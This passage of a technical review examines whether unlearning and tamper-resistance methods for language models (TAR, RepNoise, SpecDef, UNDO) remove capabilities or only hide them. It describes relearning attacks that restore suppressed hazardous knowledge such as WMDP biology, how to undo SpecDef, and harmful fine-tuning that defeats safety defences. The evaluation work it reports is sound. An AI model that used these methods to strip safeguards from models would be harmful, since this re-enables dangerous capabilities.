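Multiplying an activation h_ℓ by J_ℓ approximates what the later layers would make of it, and the model's output matrix then converts the result into a score for every token. The researchers count an answer as accessible if one of its tokens ranks among the top ten in any of the middle-to-late layers they examine. They include only questions for which the model does not give the answer. With A as the share of accessible answers, the score is

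J-Access = (A_suppressed − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

where the control never trained on the forgotten data. With invented figures, if 90% of the answers are accessible in the original model, 20% in the control and 68% in the suppressed model, the score is 0.69.

That is also the median for the 398 publicly released models they examined, which had unlearned a tenth of TOFU's fictitious authors with eight methods. In 85% of these models, the forgotten names were more accessible than in the control. The median was 0 for NPO and 1 for plain training on "I don't know".

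The researchers then relearned a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Part of this correlation may come from how much each model had forgotten. Recovery meant reaching half of the original model's average probability for the answers, and a weakly suppressed model starts closer to that threshold. A second outcome, which accounts for this better, is the share of held-out facts that came back minus the share that the control produced after the same training. The score's correlation with this outcome was 0.35, or 0.33 after adjusting for how well the models had forgotten and how useful they remained. It was only 0.18 among the models that passed the standard test of forgetting.

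J-Access did not predict which facts would return after relearning. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, it scored 0.504. The probability a model gave to each answer before relearning did slightly better, at 0.582. The researchers suggest that unlearning closes a retrieval route shared by all the facts, so reopening it with facts about a few authors revives others, however strong their remaining traces are. If relearning instead repaired each trace separately, we would expect the better-preserved facts to return first. The test may have missed such a pattern, though, because the score for a single fact is noisy.

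A low score doesn't prove deletion either, because training can make answers harder for the Jacobian lens to detect without removing them. When the researchers added a penalty on accessibility to the unlearning objective, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that relearning recovered rose from 28% to 39%. Lee, Kim and Jo's depth score, which relies on activation patching, hardly changed.

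## Fast return through components other than the original ones

Relearned activations may differ from the original ones because other parts of the network now implement the capability. One test is to delete the components that originally implemented it, so that relearning cannot restore the capability by uncovering them.

### Place names after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deleted neurons tied to place names from three small language models: DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and a twelve-layer GPT-2. They first trained each model for three epochs to label the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. To find the neurons, they averaged each one's activation over location tokens and over other tokens, then ranked the neurons by the difference. They set the weights of the top half to zero and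 retrained the models on the same task. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines what share of the names a model finds with how often its labels are right.

| Model and neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
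| DistilGPT2, as many random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two epochs, or about 3,700 gradient steps, but the original training took only three epochs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model relearned the task much faster than it first learned it. It also has no control model that had never been trained on the task, which matters because the retraining data contain thousands of labelled place names. The DistilGPT2 result is even less informative. Deleting its place-name neurons did much less harm than deleting random ones, so the ranking had probably missed the neurons the task depended on.

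The experiment is better evidence about where a capability returns. The last layer of DistilBERT contained 22% of the neurons in the upper half of the ranking before pruning and 9% afterwards, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. These figures show where the responses to place names are strongest, but not how strong they are, because a ranking always has an upper half. For DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues give the last layer's share in the unpruned model as 26% in one comparison and 7% in another, which makes the reported shift in that model hard to trust.

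Lo and colleagues also asked whether the neurons that took up place names had started with related meanings. For each neuron, they found the five tokens that best accounted for its activity, converted them to word vectors and compared the averages before and after retraining. One DistilBERT neuron initially responded to words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, "Maltese" and "Malaysian" topped its list, which still included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to have had a related meaning beforehand, but the scatter was wide, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had taken up place names.

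The surviving neurons may have held a residual trace, a weaker version of the place-name mechanism, or retraining may have built a new mechanism from related features. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the pruned Llama models regained far more than a never-trained control learned, so something did survive outside the pruned neurons.

### A first language in the early layers

Children adopted abroad usually lose their first language, but some relearn its sounds faster as adults than people who never heard it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, simulated this with speech recognition models with 109 million weights. Each model has a twelve-layer encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. In the main example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 updates, switched abruptly to French, and returned to German once the model had mastered French.

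The model seemed to lose German within 4,000 updates of the switch. When attached to the changing encoder, the original German decoder predicted the next piece of text correctly 25.9% of the time, about as often as with shuffled input (25.4%), so it was getting almost nothing useful from the sound. This test may overstate the loss, since the old decoder can only read activations in the form it was trained on. Linear probes for German speech sounds did better on the model's first four layers than on those of a French-only model. The advantage shrank in the middle layers and was absent from the last four.

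When training on German resumed, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than a control that had started with English before switching to French. An early start in English therefore saved only about 2%, so most of the lead came from the earlier exposure to German. But the lead was modest compared with the German-first model's earlier advantage in French, where it had reached 80% accuracy with 30% fewer updates than a model starting from random weights. General skill at processing speech therefore saved more training than the specific trace of German did.

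To locate the trace, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of encoder layers between the German-first and French-only models. Each model encodes sound in its own way, so layers from one don't fit directly into the other. The researchers therefore froze everything except the first and last fully connected parts of the exchanged layers and trained those parts on French for 2,000 steps. Then they trained both hybrids on German. Because both were spliced in the same way, any general harm from splicing should slow them equally, and the remaining difference in speed should reflect which layers had been exposed to German.

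The lead was smallest after the researchers swapped the first four layers. Plantinga and colleagues say in one passage that it disappeared and in another that it lost a significant fraction. Either result would point to the early layers without implying that the whole trace was there. If the early layers contribute e to the lead, the other layers contribute o, and the contributions add up, the original lead is e + o. After the swap, the French-only model has the early layers that were trained on German, so the lead becomes o − e. A lead of zero would therefore mean that the early layers had contributed half of the original lead. If they had contributed all of it, the French-only model would have overtaken the other. The French adaptation step could also have erased some of the trace before the test.

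These results fit a partial trace better than an intact mechanism with a suppressor. The model still needed about 86% as many steps as the French-only model. After the switch, its first four layers were slightly more similar to a German-only model's than the French-only model's layers were, but its other eight showed almost no extra similarity. Much of this extra similarity also appeared in the control that had started with English, so the similarity scores alone don't show that the trace came from German. The relearning comparison is better evidence that it did.

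### Savings for a single fact

Hermann Ebbinghaus described faster relearning in people in 1885, and psychologists call it savings:

savings = (steps without earlier learning − steps to relearn) / steps without earlier learning

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured relearning savings for single invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. One version learned the fact, a control saw the name and the answer in separate sentences but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all three on about 3,000 other facts and, when most of the first version's advantage had gone, taught each the true fact.

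The model that had once learned the fact needed about 0.7 fewer steps than the control. A comparable fact that the model had never seen took about four steps, so the savings were roughly 18%. The version that had learned a wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so the savings are unlikely to have come from practice at answering that question. The first model still slightly favoured the right answer before relearning, so forgetting was incomplete, but its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this statistically.

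Savings this small don't show how much of the fact survived. If a new fact takes only four steps to teach, relearning a suppressed fact can save at most four steps, even if the original copy is intact. The speech models took long enough to learn German that an intact mechanism could have produced a much larger lead.

### Why relearning some items restores others

Retraining a network on some forgotten items can also improve its recall of others. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, then disturbed its weights by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much, and the result held even when they retrained it on only 10. The pairs were random, so the network could not infer one from another. Hinton and Plaut explain that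 each pair was stored across many weights, and that retraining on some pairs pushed all the weights back towards their old values. They had not trained the network to withhold anything.

People sometimes show a similar effect. Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001) had volunteers learn the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, practising some positions also brought back others. Other studies have not found this, but Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that it should happen on average in a simple kind of network.

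The network has n weights w and a single output, w · x, for an input x. Suppose it has learned at most n associations perfectly, with weights w₀. Random damage v then changes the weights to w₁ = w₀ + v.

The gradient for each association is a multiple of its input, so relearning a subset can only move the weights along the inputs in that subset. Gradient descent ends at the nearest point to w₁ that gives the right answer for the whole subset, which is the projection of w₁ onto the subset's solutions. The original weights w₀ are among those solutions, because they solved everything. If P is the projection onto the directions spanned by the subset's inputs, relearning produces

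w₂ = w₀ + (I − P)v

Relearning therefore removes the damage that lies along the relearned inputs and leaves the rest. For a held-out item with input x, the squared error is (x · v)² before relearning and (x · (I − P)v)² after it. If v has squared length s and is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected errors are

before: s · ‖x‖² / n

after: s · (‖x‖² − ‖Px‖²) / n

The expected error falls by the fraction ‖Px‖²/‖x‖², where x is the held-out input and Px is its projection onto the span of the relearned inputs. For example, if the relearned input is (1, 0) and x is (0.6, 0.8), then Px is (0.6, 0) and the expected error falls by 36%. The expected error stays the same only if x is at right angles to every relearned input.

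Relearning can still increase the held-out item's error in a particular case. With damage of (4, −3), the held-out item starts with no error, because 0.6 × 4 = 0.8 × 3. Relearning removes the 4 and leaves an error of 2.4² = 5.76. Stone and Jupp found that relearning helps 68% of the time, averaged over random associations in a network with two weights. That probability approaches 1 as the network grows, if the number of associations grows with it.

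When inputs point in random directions, relearning n₂ associations in a network with n weights removes an average of n₂/n of the error on the others. In Stone and Jupp's simulations with 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations removed about half of it. Under the same rule, relearning a thousand unrelated facts in a language model with eight billion weights would remove about one part in eight million. The effect can therefore matter in large models only if the facts overlap. For small changes to the weights, the gradient of the model's output corresponds to the input x, and questions in the same format can have similar gradients, as they did in TOFU.

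Hinton and Plaut calculated the effect of overlap for inputs made of zeros and ones. Two random inputs of this kind have a cosine of about 0.5. At the start of retraining on 50 associations, a held-out one improves at

50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

times the rate of a retrained one. The 0.25 is the square of the cosine. One factor of 0.5 measures how much a weight change for one association affects the other, and the second measures how closely their errors agree after random damage.

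The benefit to held-out associations fades as retraining continues, because the errors on the retrained ones shrink and there is less left to correct. For 50 inputs with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, the projection formula gives a final reduction in the held-out error of

50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 0.49

Held-out items thus improve almost as fast as the retrained ones at first, but they recover only about half of what they lost.

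### Damage that shrinks the weights

The linear result depends on the damage being unrelated to what the network had learned. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) studied the same network but replaced random damage with decay, which multiplies every weight by the same factor r. Relearning some associations then makes performance on the others worse on average.

After decay, the network outputs r · d for every association, where d is the right answer. Relearning a subset restores the part of the weights that the subset determines. This changes each held-out output by an amount that depends on the subset's answers and is unrelated to the held-out answer. With random answers of variance 1 and weights shrunk to half their size (r = 0.5), the expected error on a held-out association is 0.25 before relearning. Stone and Jupp predicted that relearning would raise it by about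 another 0.25, and their simulations matched this. Decay had not deleted the held-out associations more thoroughly than the relearned ones, since doubling all the decayed weights would have restored both exactly.

Fine-tuning changes a model in ways that depend on the training data. These changes are neither purely random damage nor uniform decay, so neither result predicts how much a real model will recover.

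### Distinguishing an intact mechanism from a residual trace

A model can recover held-out facts after random damage to its weights, even when no suppressor is present. This recovery is still evidence, in Deeb and Roger's sense, that the weights contained the facts, because damaged weights can retain a great deal of information. It doesn't show whether the old mechanism was intact.

It is more informative to measure how completely the held-out facts return. Suppose each input to the linear network consists of a part shared by all items and an equally long part of its own, orthogonal to the shared part and to every other item's own part. Any two inputs then have a cosine of 0.5, as in the example above. After random damage, relearning 50 items leaves 51% of the expected error on held-out items. If the damage is instead a suppressor, a change to the weights along the shared part only, relearning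 the same 50 items leaves 1/51² of the held-out error, or about 0.04%, because the 50 inputs almost completely determine the shared direction.

An experimenter should therefore continue relearning until performance on the held-out facts stops improving, then compare the final loss on those facts with the original model's. Accuracy is a worse measure because a model gets a multiple-choice question right as soon as the correct answer becomes more probable than the others, which may happen while half the damage remains. Even if the loss stays above the original model's, the result is ambiguous, because several suppressors covering different facts would also produce it.

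Recovery without training better distinguishes an intact mechanism from a damaged one. If deleting a few identified neurons fully restores the capability, as it did in some of the letter counters, the mechanism must have been intact. Deleting a small set of neurons can't undo random damage to every weight, so what remains of the mechanism needs training to repair it.

An experimenter can also delete the original components after relearning. If the capability survives, other components now produce it, as Lo and colleagues concluded for place names. If it disappears, relearning either uncovered the old mechanism or repaired it in place, and the experimenter can distinguish these only by testing the model before relearning.

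The length of the suppression training is a less reliable guide. Some traces seem to settle at a stable level instead of fading steadily, so a lasting lead may not come from an intact mechanism. In the speech models, the similarity to a German-only model stopped falling after about 15,000 updates on French. Zhou found nearly constant savings between 50 and 250 steps of training on other facts, although the model's recall of the fact varied considerably over that period.

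## Slow or failed revival and what it shows

If a suppressed model relearns a capability much faster than a control learns it, the suppressed model probably kept some of what it had learned. Slow or failed relearning doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the capability, because a developer can slow relearning without changing the mechanism behind the capability, and an experimenter can do the same by accident.

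### Slow relearning with an intact mechanism

Sharper loss surfaces force gradient descent to take smaller steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use this to slow training on purpose. Any weight matrix W factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ holds the singular values, the amounts by which W stretches its inputs. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest few singular values by a chosen number, giving Σ̃, and inserts an extra layer that shrinks them back:

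(U Σ Σ̃⁻¹ Uᵀ) · (U Σ̃ Vᵀ) = U Σ Vᵀ = W

SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it removes no capabilities. But it makes the loss so sharp that training is stable only at learning rates too small to have much effect. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, takes under 15 seconds. Anyone who notices the extra layer can multiply the two matrices together to recover the original weight matrix W. More generally, Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training after a broad class of such methods, though this increases the model's size linearly.

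A flat loss surface can also make relearning slow when the capability is intact. Suppose a model outputs g(s) · m(x), where m is an intact mechanism that already gives the right answer, and g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is a gate that fine-tuning has closed by lowering s to −10. With the gate this far closed, the gradient on s is almost zero. With a squared-error loss, a right answer of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent takes about 220,000 steps to open the gate halfway, compared with about 1,700 from s = −5. For most of that time the loss hardly moves, and the model looks as if the capability is gone. Adam, which rescales small gradients, opens the gate from −10 in about a hundred steps or fewer.

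Revival can fail just because the learning rate is unsuitable. Rosati and colleagues applied relearning to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been suppressed with different methods, then tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Each cell gives the number of training steps, then the final accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy before relearning | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
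| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps, 30.7% | 126 steps, 60.9% | 66 steps, 63.8% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 steps, 46.8% | 40 steps, 62.9% | 30 steps, 62.7% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 steps, 55.8% | 40 steps, 62.5% | 30 steps, 63.4% |

At five times the smallest learning rate, the TAR model recovers the knowledge in a quarter of the steps, although at the smallest rate it seems to have lost it permanently. TAR slowed relearning, since the other two models needed only 40 steps at the higher rate, but a delay of 86 steps is poor evidence that the knowledge was deleted.

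TAR and RepNoise belong to a family of methods that train for resistance directly. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the released weights θ so that the attack goes badly:

L = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = θ after the simulated attack

Some defences add a penalty R for successful attacks, weighted by λ, to the loss L_align, which keeps the model safe and useful. In TAR, R is lowest when the model is still maximally uncertain about the forgotten subject after the attack. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, which leaves less information for the gradient to use. The unlearning method of Tran and Woo also aims to maximise relearning delay. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a test because, once developers optimise for slow relearning, its speed is no longer an independent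 sign of what the model kept.

### RepNoise and TAR under other people's tests

Deeb and Roger applied their held-out test to a model that RepNoise's developers had supplied. They tried more learning rates and training lengths than they did for any other method, and the best settings raised accuracy to the level the original model reached after the same retraining. They did not test TAR, but noted that its developers had found it vulnerable to LoRA-style fine-tuning.

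Siddiqui and colleagues tested TAR on image classifiers. They first made ResNet-18 forget atypical airplanes with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or Weight Distortion, then applied TAR as a second phase. TAR added no resistance to relearning after any of the three. Two of their own methods did add resistance after SCRUB and Circuit Breakers. One pushes the weights away from the original model's, and the other raises the loss halfway between the original and unlearned models. TAR was designed for language models and had to be adapted, so this result is weak evidence of how it performs on them. Still, TAR failed to slow even a mild attack of ten epochs at a single learning rate.

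Because the attack was mild, the results of the methods that did well also call for caution. Weight Distortion resisted relearning at the one learning rate tested, 10⁻⁵, but the experiment doesn't show what a sweep of learning rates would have recovered.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that its method, TAR, delayed relearning for a limited time. The developers trained against simulated attacks of only 64 steps, yet the loss on biology text stayed on a plateau for about 500 steps of a real attack. After that, five runs of 1,000 steps diverged, although they differed only in the order of the training data. An independent team had already found this variation. The developers found that their runs had earlier looked consistent because a software library had overridden their random seeds, so runs meant to differ had used the same data order.

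RepNoise's results vary even more. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another method, BECON, using a score for harmful output after 20 epochs of harmful fine-tuning, where lower is better. Across three random seeds, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise did better than BECON only on the first seed, so a single run could have ranked either method first.

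According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), when an attack gets past TAR, such as one that uses a learning rate outside the simulated range, TAR's developers add it to the simulated attacks and train again. This can close each known gap, but it gives no assurance about attacks that nobody has simulated.

### What happens when training continues

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested whether resistance lasts if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They built six defences into each of four open models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. Each run lasted 3,375 steps at one of three learning rates, and they measured harmfulness from 0 to 1 at 21 points in each run.

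Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 for the undefended one. The VAA defence kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but that model had already lost much of its general ability. Before the attack, it scored 0.425 on a set of ordinary questions, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so it may have been too damaged to learn harmful answers well.

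Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested a wider range of attacks. They subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of different settings for each combination, and counted only results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Five of the models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct variants with added defences, including TAR. The worst attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred.

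Both studies measure willingness to answer harmful requests. Thousands of compliant examples could teach that to almost any capable model, so the results don't show that the defended models had kept a suppressed mechanism. They do show that how well a model resists one amount of fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict how well it resists a larger amount. The same applies to unlearning. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, RepNoise and a method that seeks flat regions of the loss held up worse after 500 steps of relearning than after 40.

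### Distilling the suppressed model into a new one

The best candidates for actually removing a capability are methods that change the network that holds it. Lee and colleagues trained a model that knew English and Korean to copy the outputs of an English-only model, but it still relearned Korean quickly. They also trained a second student, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It behaved like the first student but relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in a pair of models that had to forget multiplication and division. Since both students copied the same outputs from the same teacher, the difference in relearning speed must come from their starting weights.

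This supports Lee and colleagues' preferred explanation of fast relearning, which is that fine-tuning on outputs leaves information about the capability in the weights, partly because networks represent wanted and unwanted abilities together. Once the outputs are right, the training objective puts no further pressure on the network to remove that information. A network that starts from random weights has no such information to keep, so it learns only what it can get from the teacher's outputs.

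A developer has no perfect English-only model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues used a suppressed model instead. They suppressed the capability with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uniform as possible. They then trained a randomly initialised network of the same design to match the suppressed model's outputs on the original pretraining text, including the Korean. All the distilled models relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some almost matched a model pretrained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result, on arithmetic. A student can inherit its teacher's faults, and the RMU teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction while still getting 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

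Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much training as the original pretraining. The cheaper version, UNDO, starts the student from the suppressed weights after shrinking them and adding noise, using the formula with α and β given earlier. Training stops when the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues place each result on a scale from the suppressed model to the filtered one:

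robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

where P is performance on the forgotten task after relearning. A score of 1 means that relearning gets no further than it does with a filtered model. At its strongest setting, UNDO reached this level with 60% to 80% of the training steps that filtering and retraining would take.

Those steps are in addition to the pretraining that produced the original model, and the count doesn't include running the teacher. The larger saving is in labels, because filtering requires a decision about every pretraining document, while the suppression step needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

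The evidence is strong for these models because the relearning test was demanding. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, trained for 500 steps, and reported the best result at each point. They ran the same sweep on the filtered model. The models were small, though, with 100 million and 300 million weights.

Results on a larger model were less clear. The WMDP experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights that had been trained on two trillion tokens, but the budget allowed distillation on only 300 million. The table gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after distillation.

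| α | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues used a setting of 0.6 in their comparison on the small models, but here the student could only guess at that setting, so they used 0.25. Relearning was then slower than after suppression alone, but the trade-off between general ability and resistance was about the same as for other methods. They attribute this to the shortage of distillation data, a plausible but untested explanation.

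The case for removal is also weaker in principle for UNDO than for a randomly initialised student, which cannot contain the old weights. The WMDP experiments used β = 0, so the damage consisted only of multiplying every weight by 0.75, and dividing by 0.75 would undo it exactly. Any deletion must therefore have happened during the distillation that followed, and only relearning or some other test of the finished model can show whether it did.

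### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

One successful revival, with controls that rule out reteaching and reconstruction, is enough to show that a model kept some of a suppressed capability. A failed revival shows only that one procedure did not restore it, and proving removal would require every possible procedure to fail. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit of their own test, which they describe as a higher bar than earlier tests but not a guarantee of removal.

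A successful revival can be much stronger evidence than a failed one, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model kept a capability, and that an attack revives a kept capability 60% of the time and appears to revive a lost one 1% of the time. Success raises the probability that the model kept the capability to 98%, while failure lowers it only to 29%. If a wide sweep of training settings would revive a kept capability 95% of the time, its failure would lower the probability to about 5%. Repeating the weak attack would be less informative than the sweep, because runs at the same unsuitable learning rate will tend to fail together.

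If a treated model relearns a capability much more slowly than a control that was never trained on it, that can be evidence against removal, because something is obstructing training and could be hiding an intact mechanism. Teaching both models an unrelated subject helps identify the cause. SpecDef slows all learning, so a model treated with it would lag there too. This check might miss methods such as TAR, which train against attacks on one subject.

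### What a convincing failure requires

The learning rates should span several orders of magnitude, and the range is too narrow if relearning works best at either end. The sweep should also cover plain gradient descent and Adam, full fine-tuning and LoRA, and relearning texts that differ in topic and form. Some runs should perturb the weights before relearning. When Lee and colleagues did this using their shrink-and-noise formula with α at 0.05, RepNoise was much more vulnerable than it had been to their other attacks.

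Relearning should continue until further training makes no difference. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of training steps and checking that doubling the steps does not increase it, a rule they borrow from research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a classifier). They also recommend attacking an undefended model in the same way and measuring general ability alongside the target capability, since a model that has collapsed could otherwise be mistaken for one that has forgotten.

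If the relearning data can itself teach a capability, further training cannot distinguish the models once the never-trained control has learned it too. Testing on held-out arbitrary facts largely removes that limit, so Deeb and Roger's low recovery of invented birthdays after two of the unlearning methods is more informative than most failures. The seemingly irreversible forgetting that Xu and colleagues found does not meet the standard, because they never retrained those models on any of the forgotten texts.

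Every setting needs several random seeds, and the control needs the same sweep as the suppressed model, because the best of many noisy runs will look better than a typical one. Ten learning rates, three seeds, two optimisers, two fine-tuning methods and four relearning texts come to 480 runs for each model. Running one seed first and repeating only the most promising settings saves computation, provided that the control gets the same treatment.

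Researchers who design a defence are also likely to test it hardest against the attacks they have already considered. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend releasing the treated models and the code so that others can try different attacks.
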